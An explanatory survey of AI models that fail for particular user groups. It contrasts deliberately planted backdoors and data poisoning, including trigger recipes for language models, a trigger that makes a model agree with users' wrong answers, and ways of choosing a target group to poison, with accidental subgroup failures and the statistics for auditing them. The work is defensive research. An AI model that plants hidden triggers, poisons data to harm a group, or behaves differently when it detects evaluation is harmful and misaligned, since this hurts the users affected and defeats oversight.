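# AI failures that depend on who is served and where: evidence and methods for testing across whole populations

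## What these failures are and how they differ from planted triggers

Some AI models work well for most of the people who use them and badly for one group. For example, a coding assistant sold in many countries might write sound code for most customers, while its code for customers in one region runs but more often contains a security hole, such as a database query that an outsider can tamper with. Those customers ask for the same things as everyone else. The only difference is some fact about them that reaches the model along with the request, such as the language of the comments, a company name, or a country in the account settings. Auditors have reported a related pattern, tied to political context, in code from a model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

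This is a *conditional failure*, one that occurs much more often when some condition holds than when it does not. The *population* is all the users, inputs and settings a model will meet in use, in their real proportions. A *deployment characteristic* is an ordinary property of those users or settings, such as language, country, education, institution or stored user history. A *subgroup* is the part of the population that shares one or more of these characteristics. An *aggregate score* is the average result over a whole test set, and it can be good even when the model does badly on a subgroup. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 2% of requests come from the region, and that 25% of the code written for them is unsafe, compared with 5% for everyone else. The aggregate rate of unsafe code is then 5.4%, only 0.4 percentage points higher than it would be without the region.

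Security researchers have studied a closely related problem, *backdoors*, since 2017. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a model and that appears only when an input contains a chosen feature, called the *trigger*. The usual way to install a backdoor is *data poisoning*, which means adding or altering training examples to change how the trained model behaves. Much of the vocabulary for conditional failures comes from this research, though some of the terms don't describe these failures well.

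### How a planted trigger works

A customer might pay an outside firm to train an image classifier and accept it if it is accurate enough on a private set of test images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) took the role of a dishonest firm. They started with 8,612 images of US traffic signs, copied some of them, and pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each copied sign. They changed the label on the copied stop signs to "speed limit", then trained a standard detector on the mixture without changing its architecture. The detector was therefore trained both to recognize ordinary traffic signs and to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign.

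On clean images the poisoned detector averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. With the yellow square in place, it labelled 90.3% of stop signs as speed limits. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The customer's check cannot catch any of this, because the private test images contain no yellow squares. (The averages conceal a little even here. In a version that used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on *clean* speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, while the overall average dropped by less than three points.)

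The same method works on text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch with a few poisoned documents mixed in. According to Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document, then the word SUDO in angle brackets, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens (words and fragments of words). After training, the models wrote gibberish when a prompt ended in this trigger and normal prose when it did not. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to produce this behavior, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

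Such a trigger can be very precise. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and look-alike triggers did not set it off. This precision defeats ordinary testing. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small question-answering model that corrects users' wrong guesses but agrees with them when the question opens with "Quartz ledger:". Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, the same as before the poisoning, so a tester who only asks questions has to guess the phrase to find it.

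### Altered inputs and a natural part of the inputs

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoors from failures aimed at a group by using $D$, the distribution of inputs that a model naturally receives. A backdoored model behaves normally on $D$ and fails on $\mathrm{Pert}(D)$, where the function Pert adds the trigger to each input. In a subpopulation attack, nobody alters an input. The model fails on inputs from $D$ that belong to the chosen group, which a filter function $F$ marks with $F(x)=1$, and behaves normally on the rest of $D$, where $F(x)=0$.

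Jagielski and colleagues have an attacker in mind, so they measure how much the poisoning raises the error rate inside the group (the target damage) and outside it (the collateral damage). Without an attacker there is no clean model to compare against, and the natural quantity is the gap between the two parts of $D$:

$$\Pr(f(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=1)\;-\;\Pr(f(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=0),$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $y$ the right one. For a chatbot or a coding assistant, $x$ has to cover everything that reaches the model, including the operator's instructions and any stored history as well as the typed request. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, draws the same line in its taxonomy of attacks. It defines a backdoor pattern as a transformation or insertion applied to a data sample, and it files subpopulation poisoning elsewhere, under targeted poisoning.

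Population-keyed failures are easier to find than backdoors when testing on samples from $D$. Such a sample contains essentially no triggered inputs, so a larger one will not expose a backdoor. But a subgroup that makes up 2% of the population supplies about twenty of every thousand test cases. Evidence of its failures is often already in the results, but nobody has sorted them by group. Tools that search for an inserted pattern do not help find population-keyed failures, because no pattern was inserted.

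A trigger that already occurs in ordinary inputs also requires no attacker to act at the time of use. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of an attacker who wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. Tampering with the advertisement itself would mean visibly altering hundreds of billboards. If the attacker instead corrupts the model during training so that the unaltered advertisement is the trigger, every car that carries the model will make the mistake without further action by the attacker. When training produces such a fault by accident, no attacker is involved at any stage.

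A rare string triggers a failure when an attacker types it or gets it in front of the model by some trick, and an operator who learns the string can filter it out. Developers in the badly served region trigger the failure just by working there, and they could avoid it only by disguising who they are, if they knew about it. The harm also falls repeatedly on the same people. On the invented numbers above, a developer in the region can expect an average of 2.5 unsafe results in every ten requests, compared with 0.5 for a developer elsewhere.

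### Artificial or natural, planted or accidental

Discussions of backdoors tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether someone has to insert the condition that triggers the behaviour or ordinary inputs already contain it. The second is whether someone planted the behaviour deliberately or training produced it without anyone intending it. All four combinations of answers exist.

| | Planted on purpose | Learned by accident |
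|---|---|---|
| **Artificial condition** | A yellow square on a stop sign | The word "tomatoes" dropped into a film review |
| **Natural condition** | Faces from one demographic group, after poisoning | A user's education, English or country of origin |

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for triggers in 56 downloaded models that nobody was known to have poisoned. In one model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of test reviews. In an image classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels caused 93.82% of 50,000 validation images to be assigned to one wrong class. They found 315 such weaknesses, at least one in every model, while scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. They traced the weaknesses mainly to the make-up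 of the training data.

A failure can be caused deliberately and still occur under a natural condition, such as when the person served belongs to a particular subpopulation. Jagielski and colleagues added 29 poisoned examples to a face classifier's training data and raised its error by 50% in one subpopulation.

The combination that most deployed systems are exposed to is a natural condition with an accidental cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier audit that placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. All three models in the audit answered less accurately and withheld information more often when the biography described a more vulnerable user. Although the researchers wrote the biographies, they based them on the kinds of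 facts that real users mention or that a product stores.

Calling these failures accidental is an inference. Nobody has shown that anyone planted them, but that doesn't prove that nobody did, and a model's behaviour alone seldom shows which is true. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on detecting backdoors, which it calls trojans. The program's test team trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, and found that when a network keeps misclassifying one category of input, a trojan and poor training can look alike. Ordinary errors caused false alarms throughout the program. The cause matters to whoever must repair the model or decide whom to blame, but users get the same bad code either way.

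A failure's condition can also be part artificial and part natural. *Anchoring Bias* (2026) describes a backdoor for models that handle both images and text. It lowers accuracy only when the input both contains an inserted trigger and belongs to a chosen demographic group. Without the trigger, the accuracy gap between groups is close to zero, so the model passes a routine fairness check. The report's coding assistant would fail such a check if someone ran it.

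### Triggers that are meanings or topics

A trigger can be a feature of an unmodified input rather than a fixed string or a patch. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call a backdoor with this kind of trigger *semantic*, for instance when a classifier labels every purple car a bird. They add that the attacker can pick a feature that occurs naturally, such as a car colour, or one that only the attacker controls, such as a special hat. Later work, such as *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), often sorts triggers into artificial and semantic, but the hat example shows that a semantic trigger may still need someone to supply it.

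In language models, the trigger can be a topic. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies an attack called virtual prompt injection, in which an adversary poisons the training data so that the model slants its output whenever a request touches a chosen topic. Anyone can trigger the attack by asking about the topic, but if one community asks about it far more than others do, the attack affects that community more and is effectively a subgroup failure.

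A model can also respond to a broader trigger than the one it was trained on. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment on emergent misalignment, harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow task a model was trained on. The training tied this behaviour to a phrase about ducks. The rate of misalignment was 17.5% with that phrase, 23.8% with the rewording "it quacks like a duck", and near zero with no trigger. Unlike the German-switching backdoor, which look-alike strings did not activate, this one responded to phrases with similar meanings, which ordinary users are much more likely to enter by chance.

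So artificial and natural conditions differ in degree, and a workable test is how often the condition already appears in $D$. A version number in an install command is a fixed string, yet thousands of programmers will type it in the month after that version is released. Even the absence of an evaluation can be a condition, if a model can detect when someone is evaluating it.

### "Natural backdoor" and "natural vulnerability"

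The word "natural" has different meanings in different papers. Tao and colleagues use *natural backdoor* to mean one that nobody planted, although somebody must still insert the trigger. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) uses nearly the same phrase for the reverse case, in which the triggers are everyday objects that already appear in public photographs and an attacker plants the backdoor by relabelling the images. In other papers, "natural" means only that the trigger looks unforced. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) works rare words into the background text of a prompt so that they read smoothly, and *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an image editor to put sunglasses on a face. In both of these attacks, the condition is artificial and the cause is deliberate.

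An attacker can later exploit an ordinary weakness in a model. Reese and colleagues describe a classifier that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. In the training images, schools often have a soccer field nearby and military bases seldom do, so the model learns to associate soccer fields with schools. It then mislabels a base that happens to have a field. An adversary who notices this error could hide a base by building a field on it, without changing anything inside the model.

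They therefore prefer "natural vulnerabilities" to "natural trojans", though their section headings still use the older phrase. "Trojan" implies an intent to manipulate the model, and a brittle or spurious feature does not by itself show that anyone has used it. Researchers also disagree about how serious these weaknesses are. Tao and colleagues hold that attackers can exploit natural and planted backdoors equally well. The TrojAI team optimised patches against clean traffic-sign models and judged the resulting weaknesses less severe than planted triggers, which it had engineered to work almost every time. The two groups tested different models, and the TrojAI team had trained its own with some resistance to adversarial changes, so the disagreement may come more from the models than from the weaknesses themselves.

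Reese and colleagues also propose a way to measure a natural vulnerability. Let $M$ be 1 when the model errs and 0 otherwise, let $Y$ be the true class, and let $Z$ be an incidental attribute of the input, such as the lighting. The measure is the change in expected error when $Z$ moves from $z'$ to $z$ while the true class stays fixed:

$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid Z=z,\,Y=y]\;-\;\mathbb{E}[M \mid Z=z',\,Y=y].$$

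They scale each gap by its sampling error and take the largest as the score for the whole model. This is close to the gap between subgroups defined earlier, with the right answer held constant. To read it as the effect of $Z$ itself, they have to assume that the incidental attributes are independent of one another and of the true class. That assumption may be acceptable for lighting and camera angle, but people's country, language, schooling and employer are correlated, so a gap that seems to be caused by region may really be caused by language. Separating these effects requires a test that changes one detail and keeps the rest of the request the same.

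## Theory: why an average score hides a failing group

Before anyone can ask whether region or language causes a gap, somebody has to notice the gap, and the average score is a bad place to look for it. For groups that don't overlap and together cover everyone, the overall failure rate is

$$R=\sum_g w_g\,r_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the share of traffic that comes from group $g$ and $r_g$ is the model's failure rate for that group. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that one group sends 2% of the requests and the model fails on 30% of them, while it fails on 1% of everyone else's. Then

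$$R=0.02\times 0.30+0.98\times 0.01=0.0158.$$

An average failure rate of 1.58% looks low and doesn't show how the failures are distributed among users. A model that fails 1.58% of the time for everyone gets nearly the same score as one that always fails for 0.6% of users and fails 1% of the time for the rest. The average also gives a developer little reason to fix the group's failures. Bringing the group's rate down to 1% would lower $R$ by 0.58 percentage points, but cutting everyone else's rate from 1% to 0.4% would lower it by about as much without helping the group.

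Positive and negative group scores can cancel out in an average, unlike failure rates, which are never negative. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may match a country's overall distribution of answers while misjudging every subgroup, because overestimating how common an opinion is in one group can offset underestimating it in another. It recommends reporting the worst group's error beside the average, with uncertainty intervals where groups are small.

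### Seeing a failure and tracing it to a group

A test of 500 prompts drawn uniformly from the traffic contains about 10 from the group. The chance that it turns up no failure from the group is

$$(1-w\,r)^n=(1-0.02\times 0.30)^{500}\approx 0.05.$$

So the test results nearly always include at least one of the group's bad outputs. On average, three come from the group and five from everyone else. But if nobody recorded where the prompts came from, the tester sees only eight failures in 500, which doesn't look unusual, because a model that failed 1% of the time for everybody would produce eight or more about 13% of the time.

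If the tester did record the region and already suspected it mattered, three failures in ten prompts stand out against five in the other 490. A tester without that suspicion has to try one grouping after another. If the eight failures fell at random, a given set of ten prompts would contain three or more of them about once in 3,000 tries. A tester who sorts the same 500 prompts by several thousand combinations of traits should therefore expect to find a "failing group" like this one even where none exists. Chance can also hide the real failing group, because in about one test in five it produces at most one failure.

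If a group shows no failures in $n$ independent tests, its true failure rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. This is the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from solving $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which gives $p\approx\ln(20)/n$, and $\ln 20$ is 2.996. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a clinical trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for age and gender subgroups. For a subgroup, $n$ counts only the tests on that subgroup. If ten prompts produce no failures, the upper bound is 30% by the rule, or 26% by exact calculation (the approximation is rough for small $n$), so the result doesn't exclude a failure rate of one in four.

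The same arithmetic gives the number of prompts needed to see a rare event at least once. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that if an event has probability $\varepsilon$ per prompt, a test needs about $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ prompts to keep the chance of missing it to at most $\eta$. If the group supplies only 0.1% of traffic and still fails 30% of the time, the probability $\varepsilon$ of seeing one of its failures on a given prompt is 0.0003, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 10,000 prompts. Those 10,000 again include about ten prompts from the group and about three of its failures, mixed in with about a hundred failures from everyone else.

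All of this assumes that the test prompts come in the same proportions as real use. Srivastava's main results concern tests where they don't, such as a self-driving car that rarely meets snow in testing and is then sold to someone who drives in snow on every trip. Let the condition have probability $\varepsilon$ in the test and $\delta$ in use, and let $L$ be the difference in expected loss with and without it. Then for $m$ test samples, any estimate of the risk in use has an expected error, in the worst case, of at least

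$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

If one test drive in 10,000 is snowy, the tester runs 1,000 drives, and snow adds 30 percentage points to the failure rate, the estimate for a driver in snow is off by at least 6.8 points in the worst case. That case is a pair of models that behave identically except in snow, where their behaviour has nothing in common. The tester can't get around this bound by analysing mostly dry drives more cleverly, but a tester who thinks of snow can still collect snowy footage.

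### How many prompts it takes to compare two groups

A tester who suspects a particular group can compare it with everyone else directly. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

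$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates, $\alpha$ is the chance of finding a difference when there is none, and $1-\beta$, the *power*, is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. With the conventional $\alpha$ of 5% and power of 80%, the two $z$ values are 1.960 and 0.842. Suppose a coding assistant writes unsafe code for 19% of ordinary requests and 27% of requests from one region. The formula gives $7.85\times0.351/0.0064$, or about 430 prompts per group. A slightly different approximation in *Statistical primer* gives 434.

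The formula can also be solved for the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest difference between groups that a test of a given size can reliably detect. With 100 prompts per group and a baseline of 19%, it is about 17 percentage points. An audit of that size would usually miss the eight-point gap, and the auditors might then report that region makes no difference.

Rare failures are even harder to detect, because the required sample size depends on the absolute gap between failure rates, not the ratio. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 prompts per group.

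How the tester collects prompts matters as much as how many there are. If the region supplies 2% of traffic, a uniform sample needs about 12,300 prompts to detect the difference between 19% and 27% with 80% power. Sampling equal numbers of prompts from inside and outside the region, a simple case of *stratified sampling*, reduces the total to about 860.

The textbook settings may not suit safety work. Naqvi and colleagues trace the 80% convention to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who treated a false alarm as about four times as serious as a missed effect and offered this as a default for behavioural research. For a model about to be released, the missed effect may well be the worse mistake. Raising the power to 90% increases the number of prompts needed in the example from 430 per group to about 580.

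A more common mistake is to count twenty rewordings of one coding task as twenty cases, when the formula requires independent ones. The usual correction multiplies $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts in each cluster and $\rho$ measures how similar their outcomes are. Even a $\rho$ of 0.05 with twenty prompts per cluster nearly doubles the requirement, to about 840 per group. Significant results from undersized studies also tend to overstate the effect, because only estimates that happen to be large reach statistical significance. Naqvi and colleagues advise treating published effect sizes as upper bounds.

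### Intersections and false alarms

With $k$ yes-or-no deployment characteristics, such as whether the user writes in English or whether the employer is a hospital, there are $2^k$ possible groups. Ten characteristics make 1,024 groups, so a 10,000-prompt test has an average of fewer than ten prompts per group. Real traffic is uneven, so some groups will have even fewer. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes attaching confidence intervals to estimates for such groups, because a point estimate from a tiny group can be almost pure noise.

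If a model treats everyone identically and all 1,024 groups are tested at the 5% level, about 51 of them will show a statistically significant difference by chance. The crude remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests and so keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. This correction requires larger samples. In the example of 19% against 27%, each group would need about 1,320 prompts instead of 430, or about 1.35 million in total.

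Checking one trait at a time avoids this problem but can miss a failure completely. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population split evenly and independently by race and gender, and a classifier that accepts exactly the black men and the white women. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but rejects every black woman. They found milder versions of this in classifiers trained on real data with standard methods.

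### Auditing rich families of groups

Kearns and colleagues therefore set a standard for every group in a whole family, for instance all the groups that some combination of traits picks out. A model passes if, for every group $g$ in the family,

$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g)\le\gamma,$$

where $\alpha(g)$ is the group's share of the population, $\beta(g)$ is the distance between its rate and the overall rate, and $\gamma$ is the tolerance. They apply this to a classifier's rate of positive decisions, and a similar definition covers false positives. Nothing prevents a tester from applying it to failures.

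Multiplying by the group's share keeps the data requirement modest. With $d$ traits, the number of groups grows as $2^d$, but the number of test cases needed grows only linearly with $d$. This is consistent with the figure of 1.35 million prompts because the standard requires much less accuracy about small groups. In the opening example, $\alpha$ is 0.02 and $\beta$ is 0.284, so the product is 0.0057. With a tolerance of 0.01, the standard would pass this group, for whom the model fails 30% of the time, but would flag a three-point gap across half the population.

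The remaining obstacle is computing time, because searching for a mistreated group amounts to trying to predict the classifier's decisions from people's traits alone. If the classifier treats a group differently, a rule based on membership in that group predicts the decisions better than guessing does. Conversely, if a rule beats guessing, either that rule or its opposite picks out a group that the classifier treats differently. Kearns and colleagues prove this equivalence, up to constant factors, for classifiers that accept half the population. The search is therefore as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule somewhat better than chance whenever the family of rules contains a good one, even if none fits perfectly. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can do this in a reasonable time on all data, even for families as simple as combinations of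 yes-or-no traits.

This rules out a fast, general tool that is guaranteed to find the harmed group in any rich family, whatever the data. A tester can still check fifty named groups one by one. Searching a rich family can still work too, because the equivalence means that if an ordinary learning method can predict the decisions on a dataset, it can also audit on that dataset. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression as the search method on a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes, and it worked well enough to train fairer classifiers.

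A practical way to look for a failing group is to train a small model to predict an AI model's failures from facts about the user and setting, then check which users and settings it predicts the most failures for. When only 1.58% of outputs fail, always predicting success is about 98% accurate, so the search has to give the failures extra weight. A harmed group may still exist even if the search finds none.

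A fairness test has to limit which groups it considers because, as Kearns and colleagues remark, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong.

Later work has found both cases where auditing is feasible and cases where it is hard. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that it is hard to determine whether a harmed group exists, even if the audit doesn't have to identify it. For sufficiently well-behaved data, the paper gives a workable algorithm and tests for whether the data qualifies. If the data passes and the audit finds no badly harmed group, the result certifies that none exists among the groups it covers. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) suggests that this approach applies less widely. For groups that a weighted score separates from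 everyone else, it finds the problem hard even when the data follows a bell curve. It reports that most progress has been on families of groups small enough to list in full.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that an auditor needs a minimum number of queries even when choosing each one based on earlier answers. These results are all limits on detection, whereas Jagielski and colleagues prove an impossibility result for defences against subpopulation poisoning.

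### Statistical guarantees for many groups at once

If the computation is manageable and false alarms are the only problem, *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers a less conservative method than the Bonferroni correction. The method needs only the model's results on held-out data, and it can both certify groups for which the model does well enough and flag groups for which it doesn't.

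To certify, the auditor draws a new sample from the test results with replacement, recalculates every group's gap, and records the largest change from the original estimates, adjusted for group size. After several hundred repetitions, the 95th percentile of these changes sets a margin of error that holds for all the groups together. Estimation errors for overlapping groups tend to be correlated, and the method uses this correlation, which the Bonferroni correction ignores. In one demonstration with 4,000 data points, the method produced valid bounds for 1,275 overlapping intervals at once.

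Flagging uses a looser standard, because a false flag does less harm than a false certificate. The method limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected fraction of flags that are wrong. Cherian and Candès tried it on COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending, using records for 6,781 people and testing every intersection of race, sex and age group. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was at least five points above average and set the limit at 10%. Earlier work had found a disparity for African-American defendants. Cherian and Candès traced it more precisely to the younger ones, and also flagged nearly every other group under 25. The groups they flagged depended on how they measured failure. When they measured instead how often a high-risk label proved correct, they flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

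The guarantees require the held-out cases to be independent draws from the population of interest, so a certificate based on a benchmark covers the benchmark's population and not the product's users. The family of groups must also not be too complex. Formally, it needs a finite VC dimension, which most families that people can interpret have. The guarantees are exact only for large samples. In one simulation, the share of qualifying groups that the method certified rose from 14.5% with 100 data points to 71% with 1,600.

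The bounds still work least well for small groups. An unadjusted version was useless for all but the largest groups. The adjusted version does much better, but it needs a size threshold, which Cherian and Candès set at 1% of the data. A group with 0.1% of the traffic is well below that threshold.

They also suggest that a tester with no particular group in mind split the results in half. The tester searches one half for possible failing groups, for example by fitting a decision tree to the failures, then tests only those groups on the other half. This removes most of the coincidences that come from sorting the same 500 prompts in thousands of ways.

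### Multicalibration

A different approach accepts that failure rates vary and tries to predict them correctly for everyone. A predictor is *calibrated* if, for example, about 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% chance turn out positive. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) shows that calibration is a weak guarantee when it holds only for large groups. A lender could give every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a mortgage. The predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the community, but its creditworthy members would never get a loan.

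*Multicalibration* requires calibration, to within a tolerance $\alpha$, on every set in a large family $\mathcal{C}$ of possibly overlapping groups. The algorithm starts from any predictor and looks for a group, and a predicted value within that group, where predictions and outcomes disagree by more than $\alpha$. It shifts those predictions and repeats the search until no such disagreements remain. Unlike many fairness requirements, multicalibration barely reduces overall accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the mean squared error rises by less than $6\alpha$, and large corrections reduce it.

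Multicalibration can be applied to conditional failures by predicting whether a model's output will be bad. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) does this for hallucinations and safety violations, across groups of prompts such as medical questions. In the opening example, a predictor that gave every request a 1.58% chance of failure would be calibrated overall, but one multicalibrated over regions would have to give the affected group's requests a chance of about 30%. The predictor does not improve the model's answers, but it shows the operator which ones to send for a human check.

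The guarantee has gaps, and some of them fall where conditional failures are likely. It covers only groups that make up at least some fraction $\gamma$ of the population and that the available data can identify, so if a request carries no sign of the user's region, region gets no protection. The number of labelled examples that suffices grows as

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}.$$

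Adding groups to the family therefore requires little extra data, but lowering the size of the smallest protected group from 2% to 0.1% multiplies this bound by about 90. Computing time is again a problem, since Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration is as hard as weak agnostic learning. They also say that multicalibration doesn't correct unfair data. For example, if reviewers overlook bugs in one region's code, the predictor will learn to rate that code as sound.

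Even the usual error measure can hide a failing group, because it weights each group by its size. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes that a small group can add little to the total even when its predictions are badly wrong, so it also divides each group's error by the group's size and reports the largest result.

Companies already use the technique despite these limits. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that doesn't need the groups to be named in advance and is now part of hundreds of production models at Meta. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses MCGrad to correct AI judges, which grade other models' outputs and can, for example, favour long answers. In subgroup testing, a judge that grades answers to one group's prompts more harshly will report a gap that the tested model didn't cause. MCGrad matched or beat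 the other correction methods on every dataset in that paper's comparison.

### Models that tie on the test set and differ in use

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) varied the model rather than the test. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data. Which of these models a developer gets then depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets the randomness in training.

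They fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed. The copies performed almost equally well on the standard test, but their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Sampling noise would rarely produce an increase in variation this large (p = 0.007).

In a genetics example, researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from mostly British data, each using a different but nearly equivalent set of genetic markers. All performed about equally well on British test subjects. On non-British subjects, performance varied widely, and a predictor's rank on the British test barely predicted its rank on the non-British one (a correlation of 0.135). Choosing the model with the best average score would have been close to choosing at random for the non-British patients.

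The evidence on skin type is weaker. Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions differed more within some skin types than they did overall. This extra variation was unlikely to be due to chance for one type, with 798 test images (p = 0.03), but could easily have been due to chance for another, with 437. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

A held-out test can still reveal the difference between two models with the same average score if it contains enough cases from a group and somebody examines those cases separately. But a subgroup result applies only to the particular model tested, and retraining with the same data and code may not reproduce it. The language model in the study was BERT, which has 340 million parameters and is tiny by current standards, so the size of the spread may be different in today's systems.

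Developers also update models after an audit. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) examines how many samples an auditor needs when developers can make such updates. For a finite set of possible models, checking that two groups receive positive decisions at equal rates can take more samples than learning the whole model.

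## Experiments that plant a failure in one group

An auditor who finds that a model does worse for one group seldom knows how the model would have behaved without whatever caused the problem. An experimenter can find out by training one model on clean data and another on the same data plus some corrupted examples about one group. The experimenter also knows which group the second model should do worse for, and so can measure how often a detection method misses the failure. These experiments can't show how common such failures are in real products, because the experimenters cause the failures deliberately.

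### Choosing a group and poisoning it

Jagielski and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2020. Their attacker can add examples to the training set but can't see the rest of it or the finished model's parameters, and doesn't change the inputs that users later send. The attacker has separate data of the same kind and enough computing power to train a similar model on it.

They tried two ways of choosing the group. *FeatureMatch* relies on annotations. If every record lists race, gender and education, the attacker picks one combination, and the group is everyone who matches it. *ClusterMatch* works without annotations. The attacker trains a network on the separate data, records its last-layer activations for each example, and uses a standard algorithm to sort the examples into 100 clusters. Examples in one cluster produce similar activations, though a person might have no name for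 what they share.

To poison a group with $m$ examples, the attacker takes another $\alpha m$ examples of that group from the separate data, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training set. Jagielski and colleagues used $\alpha=0.5$, 1 and 2.

With $f$ for the model trained on clean data, $f_p$ for the poisoned one and the filter function $F$ from earlier, the target damage (the extra error inside the group) is

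$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(f_p(x)\neq y)-\mathbb{1}(f(x)\neq y)\mid F(x)=1\big],$$

and the collateral damage is the same quantity for $F(x)=0$. Both use test examples that the attacker never had, so high target damage means that the failure extends to new members of the group.

### How much damage a few examples do

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, 126 poisoned images (about 0.5% of the training set) raised the error in one cluster by 74 percentage points. On the UTKFace dataset, the 29 poisoned faces mentioned earlier (about 0.4% of the training set) raised the error in one cluster by 50 points.

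The 74-point rise in the target group's error added less than 0.4 points to the image model's total error. In the most damaging attacks, collateral damage to everyone else averaged 1.3 points for that model and 2.9 for the face model, so this modest harm raised total error more than the much larger harm to the target group did.

These are the worst results among 100 clusters, and each was measured on few test images (about 50 for CIFAR-10 and 25 for UTKFace), so chance probably inflates them. But at $\alpha=1$, the damage across the ten worst clusters still averaged 52 points on CIFAR-10 and 33 on UTKFace, which is too much for a few chance results to explain.

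Groups that people would recognize were usually harder to damage than clusters, but they could still be damaged. In census data, an income-prediction model's accuracy on Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. A model that classifies faces by gender fell from 100% to 60% accuracy on Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60. That 40-point drop was the same at every dose, which suggests that the test set held only a handful of these faces. Accuracy on white people aged 30 to 45 fell by about 15 points.

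The face model received only pixels, not anyone's race or age. Mislabelled faces from one demographic group still made it fail on new faces from that group, so it had evidently learned enough about these traits to treat the group separately.

The attack did the most damage when it targeted groups that were clustered by the model's own internal representations. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked a small network trained on CIFAR-10, damage to the five worst clusters averaged 32.7 points if the images were clustered by the network's last layer and 18.7 if they were clustered by raw pixels. In a larger network, the average fell from about 62 points to 16 when the clusters came from a different architecture. If accidental failures are also concentrated in the model's own clusters, some of the worst-served groups won't match any category on an auditor's list.

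The first results on text were weaker. In a film-review classifier built on the language model BERT, the damage stayed below 5 points at the two lower doses when training adjusted only the top of the network. When training adjusted all of BERT's layers, one cluster lost 50.6 points at the highest dose.

### Why automatic defences struggle

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that *locally dependent* learners, which decide how to treat each group using only that group's training examples, have no defense against an attacker. Suppose that $n$ examples fall into $k$ separate groups and that the learner gives each group its most common label. The smallest group has at most $n/k$ examples. If the attacker adds an equal number with the opposite label, the vote is tied, and nothing within the group shows which half is genuine.

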